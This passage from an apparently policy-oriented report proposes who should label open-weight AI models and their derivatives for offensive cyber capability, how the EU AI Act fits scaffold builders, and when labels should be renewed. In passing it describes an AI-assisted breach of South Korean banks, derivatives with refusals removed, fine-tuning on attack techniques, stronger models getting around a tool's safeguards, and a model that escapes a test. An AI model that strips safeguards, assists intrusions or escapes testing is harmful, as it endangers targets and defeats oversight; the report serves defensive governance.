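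The report's South Korean example is more relevant. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the chairs cite, the attacker used an open-source tool for testing network security, built in China and running on a DeepSeek model. A label for the DeepSeek model alone might not have warned the banks, because the attack also depended on the tool.

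### Who should label a derivative

A derivative is a model made by modifying another. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivatives on the hosting platform Hugging Face, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. Four parties could be responsible for labelling a derivative, and they differ in what they control, what they can foresee and what the labelling would cost them.

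| Party | Control | Foresight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Complete before release, none over copies | Knows that users will remove safeguards; cannot know every later use | Low for the original model, impossible for every derivative |
| Fine-tuner | Chooses the new training data | Knows what the data should teach | Small for a company, heavy for a hobbyist |
| Hosting platform | Can require a label or remove a file | Knows little beyond what uploaders declare | Small per model, large in total |
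| Scaffold builder | Chooses the tools, memory and instructions | Knows how the tool works with today's models, but not with later ones | Moderate, since builders usually test their own tools |

The original developer should do most of the labelling. If its label already covers the model without refusals and after training for attack, a derivative that only removes the refusals can inherit that label, and so can one that Airbnb has adapted to summarise support cases.

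The fine-tuner should write a new label if the training could have made the model more capable of attacks than the old label states. Training on attack techniques meets this condition. Heavy training in programming may meet it too, because a model that writes and debugs software better may also hack better. A company such as Anysphere could afford a quick test to find out whether its model does.

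A platform could make each uploader name the parent model and then display the parent's label automatically. Testing every derivative would be too expensive. At AISI's price for GLM-5.2, ten runs on a simulated network would cost $460, so testing 113,000 derivatives this way would cost about $52 million, excluding staff. A platform could test the most downloaded 1% for about $520,000, but it would miss any derivatives that people share privately.

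The scaffold builder is the hardest case. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. In their own experiment that was the builder, since ordinary software around a small model did nearly all the work. Yet they found no role in the EU's AI Act that clearly fits this person. Their argument runs as follows:

- The act gives duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Someone becomes a provider by putting a system on the market or into service, and a builder may only use the scaffold internally.
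- Someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its provider, but a general-purpose model with open weights may not count as a high-risk system in the first place.
- The duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's developer. Companies that build on the model have lighter duties, mostly about information.
- Under the Commission's guidance of July 2025, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing that went into training the original. A scaffold uses none.

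The one-third rule would also miss most malicious fine-tuning, because the computing for it costs a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs to train.

Riegler and colleagues accept that a court might interpret one of these categories broadly enough to cover a scaffold builder. They also cite the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes a manufacturer responsible for the security of a finished product, including any free software inside it. Following that sensible precedent, a company that sells an automated hacking tool could label the whole tool, including the model, much as a carmaker is responsible for brakes it bought from a supplier.

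Happe and colleagues give the main reason for caution. A builder might add good safeguards to a tool, and a user might later swap in a stronger model that gets around them. The tool would not have changed, and the builder could not reasonably have predicted what the new model would do. Blaming the builder would mean judging an old decision by knowledge nobody had at the time.

Each label should cover only one pairing of a tool with a named version of a named model, and the builder would report what the tool did with that version. Anyone who sold or hosted the tool with a different model would have to test the new pair. Criminals would ignore the rule, as Riegler and colleagues concede about their own proposal, but defenders would still learn what the tool could do before an attacker downloaded it.

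### When to renew a label

| Trigger | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Set period | Six months, or three months for the first renewal of an open-weight label | Re-run the main tests or mark the label expired |
| Capability jump | One confirmed success at a listed limitation, or a clear rise in a success rate | Correct the label within 30 days |
| New scaffold | A public scaffold clearly beats the label's own on a shared test | Re-run the main tests with the new scaffold within 30 days |
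| Incident | Good evidence that the model took part in a real intrusion or escaped a test | Mark the label "under review" at once and re-test within 30 days |

The first renewal comes earlier for open-weight models because thousands of people start adapting a model soon after its release. The renewal periods are judgements, and a regulator should shorten them if labels keep expiring too late.

The trigger for updating a label should be stricter for limitations than for success rates, because a single success is enough to disprove a limitation. Success rates can vary by chance or because of small differences in testing. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, a difference that does not justify rewriting a label.

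More attempts make a real rise easier to recognise. With 30 attempts each time, doubling from 9 successes to 18 would be much stronger evidence than Mythos Preview's doubling from 3 to 6 in ten attempts. Two equally capable models would show a gap of at least nine successes only about 4% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Testers who find a possible jump should therefore keep running attempts until they have enough to tell whether it is real.

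The scaffold trigger could overwhelm developers if every new scaffold counted. Limiting it to public scaffolds that do clearly better on a shared test would exclude most new scaffolds. It would also exclude secret ones, but this is unavoidable because developers cannot test with tools they have never seen.

An incident should trigger a re-test even if nobody yet knows how much the model contributed. After the Korean bank breaches, testers could have run the same open-source tool with the same DeepSeek model and with other models, then run the DeepSeek model in a plain scaffold. The results would have shown other banks whether to worry about the tool, the model or the combination.

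Some developers will refuse to renew a label, go out of business or be beyond a regulator's reach. If the model's weights are open, a public institute can produce the new label instead and publish it beside the old one. This isn't possible for closed models, so a regulator would have to treat an expired label as a missing one.

Testers can also stop renewing an open-weight model's label once a newer open-weight model matches it on every line of the label at no greater cost. Attackers then have little reason to use the old model, and testers can spend their time on the newer one. The old label should stay online, marked as retired, because companies may keep running derivatives of the old model for years.
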